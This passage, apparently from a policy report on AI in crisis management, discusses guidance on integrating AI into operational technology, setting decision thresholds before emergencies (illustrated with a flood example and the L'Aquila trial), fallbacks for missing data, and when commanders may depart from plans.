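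Rescue robots that count as machinery will follow separate rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Advice for operators of infrastructure

Companies that run pumps, breakers and other industrial equipment already have more specific advice. In December 2025, the US cyber agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

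The agencies want people to stay involved in important decisions and remain responsible for safety. They advise against letting large language models make any safety decisions. They also ask operators to ensure that AI can fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations, to include AI failures in incident plans, and to guard against staff losing the skills they would need without AI. Suppliers should tell operators where their products contain AI.

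This is closer than Article 15 to what an operator needs in an outage, because it deals with the people as well as the machine. But it is voluntary, and it can't mean that a person approves every action, since some grid controls have to act too fast for that. People can control such equipment by setting its limits in advance and checking afterwards how it behaved.

Holding the operator responsible for safety is a clear rule, but it could turn a whole company into a moral crumple zone. A small water utility can't inspect a supplier's model, and it may not know that a new pump controller contains one. The rest of the agencies' advice would therefore be unfair without the disclosure they request.

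### Setting thresholds before the crisis

SAPEA argues that people should set the rules for crisis decisions beforehand, including the thresholds for action and the order of priorities. The rules should stay the same whether the forecast comes from AI, an expert or a statistical model.

Suppose closing a riverside road costs a town €20,000, and leaving it open during a flood would do €1 million of harm on average. If closing the road prevents all of that harm, the closure is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 2% (€20,000 / €1 million). Elected officials can set this threshold in advance, because it depends on how they weigh delay against safety. The forecaster then only has to supply the probability. If the road stays open because the forecast is 1%, and a flood comes, an inquiry can examine the forecast and the threshold separately.

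SAPEA's example of what happens without this separation is the trial over the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed more than 300 people on 6 April 2009. Six days earlier, experts had met in the city to discuss a series of small tremors. Before the meeting, a civil protection official wrongly told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and the official of manslaughter. Two years later, an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence from six years to two.

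An agreed threshold would have made clear that the scientists' job was to estimate the risk and that someone else had to decide how much risk was acceptable. It wouldn't have predicted the earthquake, and it might not have led to an evacuation, since most series of small tremors end without a large one.

A threshold rule also has to cover missing data. If a town evacuates when the river reaches 4 metres and the flood washes the gauge away at 3.8, the rule will never trigger. The town could decide that, during a flood warning, 30 minutes without a reading counts as 4 metres. This would cause some unnecessary evacuations, so the town might first send someone to look at the river.

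A chain of command needs time limits for the same reason. Suppose a system that needs a decision calls three people in turn and gives each two minutes to answer. If each is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail to answer once in 1,000 attempts. If a storm cuts their availability to 60%, all three fail to answer about once in 16 attempts. The plan needs a default action for when nobody answers, and the six-minute wait has to fit within the time available. Time limits can also make people ask for outside help sooner, which NATS was slow to do in 2023.

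### When events don't fit the plan

Rules set in advance depend on people having foreseen roughly the right event. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the causes of some crises become clear only afterwards, and that other crises make little sense even in hindsight. In such crises, an automated system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People can at least reconsider what the problem is, although stress makes them worse at it.

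A fixed threshold can do harm in situations it was not chosen for. The officials who decided to close the riverside road at a 2% chance of flooding were thinking of delays to drivers. If that road is the only way out of the valley and a wildfire is approaching from the other side, closing it could trap people.

A plan can specify who may depart from its thresholds, even if it can't specify when they should. This avoids leaving every decision to people's judgement on the day, which would bring back the confusion that thresholds are meant to prevent. The town might let its duty commander suspend any threshold for an hour, provided the commander records the reason and tells a deputy, who can object. The threshold would then apply again unless the commander renewed the suspension.

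Fear of blame may still stop the commander from using this power. A commander who departs from the plan and fails has to defend their own judgement instead of pointing to the plan. If inquiries punish every departure that turns out badly, commanders will keep to the plan even when it plainly doesn't fit. Inquiries should therefore judge commanders on what they knew at the time, which is another reason to record what their screens showed and which data had stopped arriving.
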